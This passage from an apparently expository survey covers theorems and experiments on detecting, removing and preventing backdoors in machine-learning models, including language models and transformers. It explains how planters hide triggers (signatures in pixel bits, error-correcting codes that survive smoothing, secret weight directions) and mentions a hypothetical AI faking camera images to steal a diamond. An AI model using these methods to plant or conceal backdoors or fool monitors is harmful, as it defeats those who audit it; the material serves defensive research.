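For $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, each batch has about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender that trains nothing from scratch. It picks a random function near the one it received, favouring functions that rarely disagree with it, and checks whether the two agree on the input. Since $f$ and $f^*$ are close, their neighbourhoods are nearly the same, and a typical function in them does not contain the change at $x^*$. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one randomly chosen function instead of many predictions.

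### A network with a billion weights

To apply the theorem to a large network, we need the network's VC dimension. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that a ReLU network with $W$ weights in $L$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $WL\log W$. For a billion weights spread evenly over 50 layers, the explicit version of their bound is about $8\times10^{11}$. The bound is nearly the best possible, because they also prove that one specially designed architecture with 48 layers and a billion weights has a VC dimension of at least about $1.5\times10^{11}$.

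That architecture is so flexible because it stores labels in the binary digits of its weights, about 160 labels in each of roughly 930 million weights. Weights used in practice have far fewer digits. A billion 32-bit weights take $3.2\times10^{10}$ bits to describe, so by the counting argument the VC dimension is at most $3.2\times10^{10}$.

With $d=3.2\times10^{10}$, the theorem guarantees the defender a 99% chance of winning only if the altered network differs from the original on at most one input in 48 trillion. A backdoor with a random 128-bit password easily meets this condition, but the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary inputs. Even when the condition holds, the defender would need more than a thousand batches of about ten trillion labelled inputs each.

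These figures describe the worst case over every function the network could compute. Real networks learn useful functions from far fewer examples than their VC dimension implies, and ARC calls the VC bounds for neural networks "notoriously weak". A defender who learns copies of the model would likewise need fewer examples, so the method may work at much larger values of $\varepsilon$, though no theorem establishes how much larger.

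### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use an efficient learner instead, and the rest of the proof still holds. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is *efficiently defendable*, meaning that a polynomial-time defender wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one over some fixed polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

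The proof assumes only that the original function is learnable. The altered one can be arbitrarily complicated, because the defender never tries to understand it. So if the company hid a password check inside an obfuscated loan model, the bank could still train copies on the model's answers to ordinary applications. If honest loan models are easy to learn, and doctored applications are distributed like ordinary ones, the copies will usually give the answer the honest model would have given.

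False alarms would be a problem when triggers are rare. In the game, the defender receives a trigger half the time, while a bank might receive one doctored application in 10,000. If the copies wrongly contradict the model on 1% of ordinary applications, the bank gets about 100 false alarms for every real trigger. That would be manageable if the bank had loan officers to review the flagged applications.

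### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient method recognises a trigger noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed procedure whose outputs look like independent coin tosses to any efficient observer without the key. The function must also be *puncturable*, which means that the key $K$ can be used to make a punctured key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. The missing output still looks like a coin toss to someone who has only the punctured key.

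The planter makes all inputs equally likely and draws a random key $K$. Its original function $f$ is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with $K$. Once the planter knows $x^*$, it punctures $K$ at that input and builds $f^*$, an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and gives the wrong bit on $x^*$. The two functions differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

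To show that the defender cannot tell the pairs apart, Christiano and colleagues change one into the other in three steps:

1. Start with $f$ and a random input, and replace the input with $x^*$. Since $x^*$ is also random and $f$ does not depend on it, the distribution stays exactly the same.
2. Replace $f$ with an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct bit for $x^*$. This circuit computes the same function as $f$, so if the planter pads the circuits to the same size, the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient defender notices.
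3. Replace the correct bit with the wrong one. To someone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss, and so does its opposite. A defender who noticed this change could predict the missing output better than chance.

The result is $f^*$ with $x^*$. The first and last pairs could differ noticeably only if one of the steps introduced a noticeable difference, and none does.

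A defender with unlimited computation would win easily, because polynomial-size circuits have only polynomial VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$. Random Fourier features show the same kind of statistical-computational gap, but here the defender is given the trigger as input. A defender who knew $K$ could also win, by computing the correct bit and comparing it with the output. ARC suggests that the planter might not need obfuscation if it had a pseudorandom function whose punctured keys hide where the puncture is.

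The original function in this proof outputs bits that look random, so it would not be useful as a loan model. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but leaves open whether one exists for the functions that people train.

The planter also has to write the circuit directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a planter who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. Training has to learn the trigger rule from those labels, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model. If training can learn the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it about as accurately. In Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the planter and the defender could learn a rule that depended on one secret position,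 but neither did better than chance on a rule based on a hard lattice problem.

This helps a defender who already has labelled triggers. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender has a single input and no label, as does the bank when the first doctored application arrives.

### Decision trees

Defence can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues give an artificial example with $2^n$ random functions. No efficient learner can predict them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the planter cannot make a valid alteration and the defender can accept every input.

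Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, with each choice of bit depending on the values already read, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most $s$ leaves. The defender runs the tree once on the input, counts the bits it reads, and flags the input if there are too many. The defender needs no other examples.

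For instance, suppose $s=1{,}000$ and the defender flags any input that takes 17 or more questions. A leaf at depth 17 receives one random input in 131,072. The original tree has at most 1,000 leaves this deep or deeper, so the defender falsely flags fewer than 1% of random inputs.

A tree can separate a very rare set of inputs from the rest only by using many questions. Suppose the altered tree's output differs from the original's on at most one input in ten billion. With probability above 99%, $x^*$ takes at most 16 questions in the original tree. Let $k$ be the number it takes in the altered tree. Any input with the same answers as $x^*$ to all of these questions reaches the same leaf as $x^*$ in each tree, so the outputs differ on it too. At least a fraction $2^{-(16+k)}$ of all inputs have those answers. This fraction can be at most $10^{-10}$, so $k$ must be at least 18, and the defender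 flags the trigger.

The argument depends on the bits being independent. If several fields of a loan application always agree, a path with 30 questions may be the most common one, so the defender would flag ordinary customers.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of comparing that answer with a prediction. They would like similar defences for other classes, but a simple extension to Boolean formulas fails. It checks whether the input gives any AND or OR gate an unusual combination of bits, and Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The formula differs from a simple two-variable formula on exactly one input, yet each of its gates receives every possible combination on at least 1/8 of random inputs. A defender would have to rewrite the formula to make the rare event visible.

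### The open question about shallow circuits

Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth fall between decision trees and general circuits in expressive power. No efficient algorithm can PAC learn them if computing cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard, as the security of RSA encryption requires. Christiano and colleagues ask whether this class is still efficiently defendable. Nobody appears to have published an answer as of October 2026.

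The hardness proof for general circuits does not settle whether all shallow circuits can be defended efficiently, because the planter would have to fit the obfuscated circuit itself into logarithmic depth. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and weights of limited precision can be rewritten as a shallow circuit, so an efficient defence for all shallow circuits would also protect such networks. A proof that no such defence exists would tell us less about neural networks, since the circuits that are hard to defend might not resemble trained networks.

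### Triggers that the planter chooses

The learn-and-vote proof requires the trigger $x^*$ to be random only in the sense that it looks like an ordinary random input to someone who knows $f$ but not $f^*$. The company may therefore build the backdoored model first and doctor applications later, as long as the doctored applications have the ordinary distribution. For example, if the last digits of ordinary applications are random, the company can overwrite them with a random password.

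The proof fails if the company can pick out unusual applications. A learner that errs on 1% of random inputs may err on every input of some rare type, and a planter who can predict which type will choose triggers of that type.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution. The defender trains its own model and may refuse a set of inputs that looks suspicious. If the VC dimension is bounded, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited time. But the paper also uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to construct a task where an attacker with fewer resources than the defender can produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every efficient defender. So even a defender who trained the model honestly may be unable to recognise a hostile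 input.

More computing time after the input arrives can sometimes change this. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs tasks on which every defence within a given training budget fails, while a defender that keeps computing after receiving the input succeeds. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

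Detection seems to require some assumption about the attacker. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use a different statistical definition of detection and prove that no detector can work against all adversaries without any information about them, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detectors can still work in specific scenarios, as existing ones do.

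### Inputs from outside the known distribution

The learn-and-vote defence works for every input distribution, but the defender has to be able to sample from the one its inputs come from. A bank can use past applications, which don't need labels because the model supplies them. If the bank then starts lending to farmers, copies trained on the old applications may disagree with the model on a farmer's application even when the application contains no trigger. This can't happen in the game, because every input the defender receives comes from the distribution it can sample.

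*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, describes the same difficulty for a more ambitious detector, which would flag an AI system whenever it produced its usual results for unusual reasons. In the essay's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The detector should raise an alarm if the AI steals the diamond and fakes the camera pictures, but not if it defends the diamond against a new kind of burglar. The researcher expected false alarms whenever a burglar brought a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. They could not settle the disagreement because they had no working algorithm.

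*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested simple detectors on language models trained to behave differently in response to simple triggers. The detectors sometimes separated anomalous inputs from normal ones very well, but the results varied widely between tasks.

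## Proofs about removing or preventing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may be able to remove a backdoor that it cannot detect. If it applies the same procedure to every model, it does not need to tell backdoored models from honest ones. A co-author of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The bank can always discard the delivered model and train its own, so a removal method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than that.

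### Answering one question with several random ones

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from the 1980s called random self-reducibility. A problem is *randomly self-reducible* if the answer to any question follows from the answers to a few random questions. The paper's introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$. Let $n$ be 10,000, so the program keeps only the last four digits, and suppose it is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random.

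Someone wants to know 3,700 + 8,512, which should come out as 2,212. The program may be wrong on exactly this input. The user therefore draws a random number, say 6,405, and asks three other questions:

1. 3,700 + 6,405, which gives 105.
2. 8,512 − 6,405, which gives 2,107.
3. 105 + 2,107, which gives 2,212.

The random number cancels out. All three answers are right with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. Without finding out where the program's errors are, the user can repeat this 101 times with fresh random numbers and take the most common result, which is wrong about 1% of the time. With 1,001 repetitions, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a billion.

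A planter would not scatter its errors at random, though. It could make every sum that starts with 3,700 come out 1 too high, which affects only one addition in 10,000. Almost every repetition would then give 2,213. A defence against a planter needs each query to have the same distribution as ordinary inputs, whatever input the bank started from, so that errors that are rare among ordinary inputs are also rare among the queries. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues go on to build constructions that meet this condition.

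### What counts as clean

Even honestly trained models make mistakes, so a definition of secure removal cannot require the cleaned model to be right on every input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead ask the defender to specify a *canonical* distribution of clean models, which depends on the task but not on the delivered model. A removal method is secure if, for any sufficiently accurate model the planter delivers, the method's output is essentially a draw from this distribution. The planter's choices then have almost no influence on the cleaned model.

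This guarantee requires the delivered model to be accurate on average and the right answers to have a known mathematical form. The bank can check the first condition with labelled examples, but it usually has to assume the second. The defender only queries the model, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how the model works inside. The same method would therefore work against a signature circuit, an obfuscated password or a secret direction in random weights.

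In Christiano and colleagues' game, the planter chooses the task and the trigger is random. Here the task is given, and the planter may choose any input to attack.

### Cleaning one answer at a time

Suppose the bank orders a model that sets interest rates from $n$ numbers about each applicant, and the right rate is very nearly a linear function of those numbers. Assume also that applications are spread evenly over a convex region, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A suspicious application $x^*$ arrives. The defender proceeds as follows:

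1. It draws a random application $x$ and extends the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region.
2. It picks a second point $x'$ on this line, in such a way that $x'$ is also evenly distributed over the region.
3. It asks the model for the rates at $x$ and $x'$, draws a straight line through the two answers, and reads off the value at $x^*$.
4. It repeats this many times, discards pairs of points that lie too close together, and takes the median of the remaining values.

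In the second step, the distance $r$ of $x'$ from $x^*$ must have density $nr^{n-1}/t^n$, where $t$ is the length of the line. This density puts most of the probability near the far end. A point chosen uniformly along the line would fall too often near $x^*$, where a planter could corrupt the model.

With a security parameter of $s$, the defender uses $320s$ pairs, and its answer is off by more than the permitted error $\delta$ with probability at most $4e^{-s}$. For $s=20$, this is 6,400 pairs, or 12,800 queries, with a failure rate below one in 100 million. The number of queries does not depend on $n$, and the defender needs labelled examples only for the accuracy check.

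However, the delivered model's rates must be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the right ones on at least 99% of ordinary applications. For $n=100$ and a permitted error $\delta$ of 0.1 percentage points, that is 0.00005 percentage points. The model must be this accurate because $x$ and $x'$ usually lie close together near the far end of the line, so extending the line back to $x^*$ magnifies small errors about a hundredfold. The planter can still control where the answer falls within the permitted error.

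A second version of the method removes this last influence on average. It compares the model's answers with labelled examples, estimates the planter's systematic error and subtracts it. The planter can still make a chosen customer's rate noisier, but cannot push its average up or down. This version assumes that the noise in the true labels is symmetric and not malicious. In theory, it also has a smaller error for large $n$, but the proven bound on its failure probability falls below 1% only with about $10^{36}$ labelled examples, though the method may need far fewer in practice.

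For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender queries $d+1$ points on each of $s$ lines and fits a polynomial through the points on each line. This takes $s(d+1)$ queries, but the errors can grow by a factor of $4(80nd^2)^d$, which is about four billion for $n=100$ inputs and $d=2$.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defender has to recover the true value. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare the function that is zero everywhere with $(1-|x|^2)^{d/2}$ on a ball of radius 1. The two functions differ by 1 at the centre, but for $n=10{,}000$ and $d=4$ they differ by less than 1/10,000 on all but a fraction $e^{-50}$ of the ball. A model that always outputs zero is therefore almost perfectly accurate for both tasks, and the defender cannot learn which value is right at the centre by querying it, however many queries they make.

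### Producing a clean model

The methods above clean one answer at a time and must run again each time the model is used. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this *local* mitigation. They also achieve *global* mitigation, which runs once and produces a clean model, for functions of $n$ bits whose inputs are uniformly random.

If the bits are written as +1 and −1, every function of them is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the bits. A function is *$\tau$-heavy* if each of its non-zero weights is at least $\tau$ in size. The method assumes that the right answers are close to such a function and that the delivered model's mean squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2$. It has two stages:

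1. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 queries the model and lists the parities that have a large weight in it.
2. The defender estimates the weights of the listed parities from fresh labelled examples, ignoring the weights they had in the model.

The planter cannot influence the list. The accuracy condition ensures that each weight in the delivered model is within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding weight in the heavy function. Weights that are at least $\tau$ in the heavy function therefore stay above $2\tau/3$ in the delivered model, while those that are zero stay below $\tau/3$. A cut-off between these values gives the same list for every sufficiently accurate model, and the defender takes only this list from the model. The cleaned model's distribution is within a negligible total variation distance of the canonical one, so even a tester with unlimited time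 could learn almost nothing from it about the planter's choices.

The number of queries is polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$. To reach an error of $\varepsilon_1$ from a model with error $\varepsilon_0$, the defender needs on the order of

$$\frac{s+\log(1/\tau)}{\tau^2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}$$

labelled examples.

Decision trees show why this can take less computation than training. Suppose each application consists of the answers to 128 yes-or-no questions, and a decision tree can reach the right decision by checking at most seven of them. A standard method for learning such a tree from random examples estimates a weight for each of the roughly 100 billion parities of up to seven bits. Computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn trees of depth $\log n$ over $n$ questions from random examples. A defender who can query an accurate model, however, needs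 only polynomial time to find the few parities that matter.

The accuracy condition is demanding here too. These trees are 1/64-heavy, and the theorem for yes-or-no outputs allows an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or one in about 590,000. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the bank would have to see the model classify about 1.8 million labelled applications without a mistake.

### What the defender must know about the task

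All these methods rely on knowing how ordinary inputs are distributed and what form the right answers take. Without that knowledge, removing a backdoor can take as many resources as training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman about learners that must work for every input distribution. Such a learner gains essentially nothing from choosing its queries, because it could instead draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole distribution, and look up the answers there. Even a model that answered every query correctly would then be no more useful to the defender than a supply of labelled examples.

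The theorems do not cover the bank's actual problem, because real loan applications are not spread evenly over a convex region and their bits are not independent coin tosses. A language model's task is even further from meeting the theorems' assumptions, because its prompts have no known distribution and nobody knows how to recover a summary of one contract from summaries of several random contracts. A narrow task inside a language model, such as modular addition, might meet them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask whether broader classes of realistic tasks have a suitable structure.

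Having many acceptable answers may not be an obstacle by itself. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), Grzegorz Głuch and Shafi Goldwasser study hostile inputs to a model that the defender trained. They prove that detecting such inputs and neutralising them are equivalent for classification. For tasks with many correct outputs, they construct two examples in which the defender can neutralise hostile inputs but provably cannot detect them. Both examples rely on cryptographic assumptions and were designed for the proof, so they do not defend existing language models.

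### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's output over noisy copies of the input, requires less knowledge of the task. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence in 2022 for models that output a number in a fixed range. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe the equivalent for yes-or-no models, which takes a majority vote instead of an average.

Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, a trigger moves the input by a distance $r$, and the noise in each input value is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy copies of the original and of the trigger form two overlapping clouds. The two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance between the clouds, which is

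$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. If $\sigma=10r$, the averages differ by at most 0.04, however maliciously the planter designed the model. If $\sigma=r/4$, the bound is 0.95 and guarantees almost nothing. The bank can estimate the average to within about 0.02 from 1,000 noisy copies.

The bank therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger is. For the signature hidden in the lowest bits of a picture, $r$ can be about 23 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Noise ten times as large would make the picture unrecognisable. In practice, much weaker noise would be enough, because changing a single bit of a signature makes it invalid. But the planter can store the signature in an error-correcting code, which tolerates some wrong bits. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoor then survives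 any noise much smaller than the trigger. A planter who knows $\sigma$ can choose a larger trigger, as long as nobody notices the change.

Noise also reduces accuracy. If the right decision changes sharply at an income of £30,000, averaging over incomes several thousand pounds higher and lower blurs the boundary. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the loss is small if the right answers and the input distribution vary smoothly on the scale of the noise. If the bank is unsure whether they do, it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on labelled examples.

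For some networks, noise strong enough to hide the trigger would also erase the network's normal outputs. With random Fourier features, for example, random changes to the input that are much shorter than the trigger already bring the network's average output close to zero.

Smoothing also ensures only that nearby inputs get similar answers, not that those answers are right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a planter who wants the wrong answer for one particular input and corrupts the model on all the inputs near it. For example, the company could have the model approve a favoured customer's application and every application resembling it. Such applications are too rare to affect the measured accuracy, and smoothing doesn't correct the answer because all the noisy copies fall inside the corrupted region. Random self-reduction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over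 all ordinary inputs.

For language models, it is unclear what a small amount of noise would be. The bank could replace or delete random words, but a trigger might be a long passage or the topic of the whole prompt. Removing such a trigger could require changing the question. There is also no natural way to average long answers, although the bank could take a vote when the answer is a single word or number.

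### Verifying the training instead of the model

The bank could also try to prevent the backdoor by making the company prove that it trained the model as agreed. In a *proof of training*, the company commits to its data and weights, so it cannot change them later. It then proves that each training step followed from the one before. The bank can check the proof with far less work than training would take. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the data or the weights except that the training was done as claimed.

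A proof of training differs from a proof of inference, which shows that an answer came from a particular model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists work on both. A proof of inference does not protect against a backdoor, because running a backdoored model exactly as delivered also produces valid proofs.

Even a proof that the company followed the training algorithm does not rule out a backdoor if the company chose the random numbers, because the backdoor in random Fourier features can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the bank can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly.

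If the bank supplies the numbers, a dishonest employee there could plant the backdoor instead. Joint coin-flipping, which Manuel Blum introduced in 1981, avoids having to trust any one party:

1. Each party draws a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.
2. Once all the commitments are public, everyone reveals their strings.
3. The parties combine the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where the number of ones is odd and 0 where it is even.

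If at least one party drew its string honestly, the result is random, because the others had to fix theirs without seeing it. A dishonest party could still refuse to reveal its string after seeing the others, so the rules need to specify what happens if a party refuses.

The shared string can seed a pseudorandom generator that supplies all the random numbers for training. In random Fourier features and the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, training never changes the first layer, so the bank can regenerate that layer from the seed and compare it with the one in the model, which takes very little computation. The comparison would reveal any tampering with the first layer, but the bank would still need a proof for the layers that training does change.

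### The cost of a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that proving a computation takes considerably more work than performing it. Neural network computations are awkward to prove because efficient proof systems handle sums and products well, while a ReLU depends on whether a number is negative. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) designed a special proof for ReLUs and combined the proofs for different layers and training steps. They knew of no earlier proof of training that could handle networks with a million weights.

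In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a system that could prove the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took about 0.13 seconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a proof of training for large language models. In October 2026 it was still under review and its code was not public.

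An auditor can instead repeat the training, which takes fewer resources. With the same data, procedure and seed, the auditor should get exactly the same weights, but different graphics processors round numbers differently, and the small discrepancies grow during training. The auditor cannot ignore them, because a planter could hide a backdoor in small changes to the weights, as Choudhary and colleagues do. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed in 2024 how to control the rounding, and exactly reproduced the training of a language model with 117 million weights on different processors. Their method still requires the auditor to train the model a second time.

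One advantage of verifying a language model's training is that the bank need not know what a right answer looks like, though it must know which procedure and data it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their remedies apply only when the company supplies just the computing power. If the company also supplies the expertise, it chooses the data and the procedure, and a proof shows only that it used the ones it chose. Developers of language models usually choose both, so a developer could train a backdoored model on poisoned data and still produce a valid proof of training.

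## Experiments with cryptographic backdoors built into real networks

Most theorems about undetectable backdoors are asymptotic, but a real network has a fixed size, stores its weights with limited precision, and may go through further training after delivery. Several groups have built cryptographic backdoors into working networks and measured how much of each guarantee remains.

### A signature check beside an image classifier

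*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* tests the signature backdoor on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, using two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). To make a trigger, the planter hides a message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored classifiers are as accurate as the originals, at about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet. On triggers, their accuracy drops to 0.8% and 1.0%, respectively. The backdoor does not activate if one pixel of the hidden data is in the wrong place.

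The theorem behind this backdoor covers only testers who query the model, and it assumes that nobody can forge signatures. The paper includes no tests of detectors. Applying the theorem to networks of realistic size poses little difficulty, because the strength of a signature does not depend on the size of the network. The input only has to be large enough to hold the signature. Signatures from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, are about 19,000 bits long, so they fit into an ImageNet picture but not into a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values.

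The time a real model takes to answer gives testers one clue that the theorem doesn't account for. With Dilithium2, reading the hidden message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture. The published algorithm reads these bits from every picture before checking whether they contain a valid signature, so a customer who timed the model would have reason to ask what else it was computing. The paper suggests faster decoding, which would make the delay less noticeable.

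The implementation also loses non-replicability, because the planter signs only a short text and the picture's true label, not the rest of the picture. Anyone with one trigger can therefore copy its signature into other pictures. The paper's proof misses this attack because it covers only forged signatures.

### Using the same circuit for protection

The paper also puts signature checks to three protective uses:

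- **Watermarking.** The owner assigns arbitrary labels to 100 pictures of handwritten digits and gives an auditor the matching signatures. With the signatures, the model outputs all 100 labels. Without them, it matches 14% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.
- **Authentication.** The model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Without one, accuracy is 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.
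- **Tracing leaks.** Each of 100 simulated users receives a copy that responds to its own set of labels. Every copy scored 100% on its own labels, and at most 23% (CIFAR-10) or 2% (ImageNet) on another user's.

All three work only if the thief cannot edit the model. The paper proves the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes the verification circuit stays in place. A thief who has the file can delete the circuit and keep the classifier, which works just as well alone. A thief who can only query the model might train a copy on its outputs, and the paper acknowledges that the copy would not carry the watermark.

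### Signature checks in language models

van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, adds signature checks to TinyBERT, a small language model that rates how similar two sentences are. The trigger is a signature of 256 characters at the end of a sentence, which anyone who reads a log of the requests will see. The thesis uses 1,024-bit RSA keys, half the minimum length in current standards. Keys of the standard length would double the length of the trigger.

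A second version makes the verification circuit look more like part of a neural network. Its signature scheme consists mostly of matrix operations, and a small network serves as the hash function, which condenses the message to a fixed length before signing. This version raised the average running time from 0.49 to 3.24 seconds, while the plain RSA version caused no slowdown. Its guarantee is also weaker, because van Harskamp adapted the hash function from an older design without proving it secure. If someone finds two messages with the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other. The thesis does not test whether someone reading the weights would notice either circuit.

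Finite precision also seems to affect the hash function, which scrambles a number between 0 and 1 by repeating a simple calculation at least 50 times. At one setting, which the thesis excludes, the numbers turned into fractions with ever smaller denominators and reached zero after 30 or more repetitions. The thesis suggests that a symmetry in the formula may be the cause, but rounding is likelier. At that setting, each repetition in effect multiplies the number by 4 and discards the whole part, which uses up two binary digits. The computer stores 53 significant binary digits, so they run out after roughly 27 repetitions. With exact real numbers, the scrambling could continue indefinitely.

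In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues had already built a cryptographic backdoor into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They wrote the cryptographic functions directly into the weights. Kaneko's result implies that poisoned training examples would not have been enough. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) states that no efficient attacker can find a trigger for this backdoor, even with all the weights, but that the construction "does not achieve full white-box undetectability". It resembles the signature backdoor in both respects.

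### Secret directions in a plane

van Harskamp also implemented the two backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues that hide a secret direction in random weights. The task is to decide whether a point lies inside a circle.

With random Fourier features, the honest network had an accuracy of 99.4% and the backdoored one 99.3%. Adding the key to the inputs reduced the backdoored network's accuracy to 6.6%, while adding random noise reduced it to 50%, so the key reverses decisions.

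The thesis calls this backdoor white-box undetectable based on the theorem, without running a detector. But the points have only two coordinates, so the secret is a direction in a plane. A tester could try a few thousand angles in well under a second and check whether any of them puts the inner products near half-integers. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing at this size, just as the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues guarantees almost nothing for their small clothing network.

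The ReLU version hardly worked. The honest network was right 54.6% of the time and the backdoored one 52.8%. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy to 45.3%, but random noise lowered it further, to 43.4%. This fits the earlier calculation that the key to this backdoor gives the planter very little advantage.

### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues worked with classifiers that people might use. They altered only the final layers, which turn the features extracted from a picture into a decision. They tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB), with ten runs for each combination of network and dataset. The trigger changes each colour value by at most 24 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives average percentages. The last column shows how often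 the trigger still worked after a defender had trained the final layers further.

| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
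| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor does not account for all of this success. In ConvNets trained on house numbers without a backdoor, the same triggers still produced the attacker's chosen class for about 29% of images.

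If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish these backdoored classifiers from honest classifiers with added noise. The security parameter is the width of the altered layer, which is 512 for ResNet-18. An attacker can increase it only by building a different network.

The theorem also limits the strength of the hidden signal. Let $\theta$ be the signal's variance along the secret direction divided by the variance of the masking noise. If the secret direction has $k$ non-zero entries and the planter alters $t$ columns of weights in a layer of width $d$, then $\theta$ must become much smaller than

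$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

as $d$ grows. For ResNet-18, with $k=22$ and $t=10$, this expression is about 17. The values of $\theta$ in the experiments were between about 9,200 and 25,600.

Choudhary and colleagues call this compatible with the theorem because the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ does not grow systematically with the layer's width. But the logarithm grows slowly. If the ratio stayed at the lowest value they used for ResNet-18, and the number of columns stayed at ten, the expression would reach $\theta$ only when the layer's width was a number with about 760,000 digits.

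A simple, efficient test exists, although these figures alone do not prove it, because a condition on growth sets no exact limit at any one size. The proof allows the tester to know the original weights, so the tester can subtract them from the delivered ones, divide each difference by the standard deviation of the noise and add up the squares. For an honest ResNet-18 with added noise, the total is about 5,120, give or take 100. In a backdoored one, the hidden signal adds about 92,000 on average, even at the lowest strength, so the test's advantage is almost 1.

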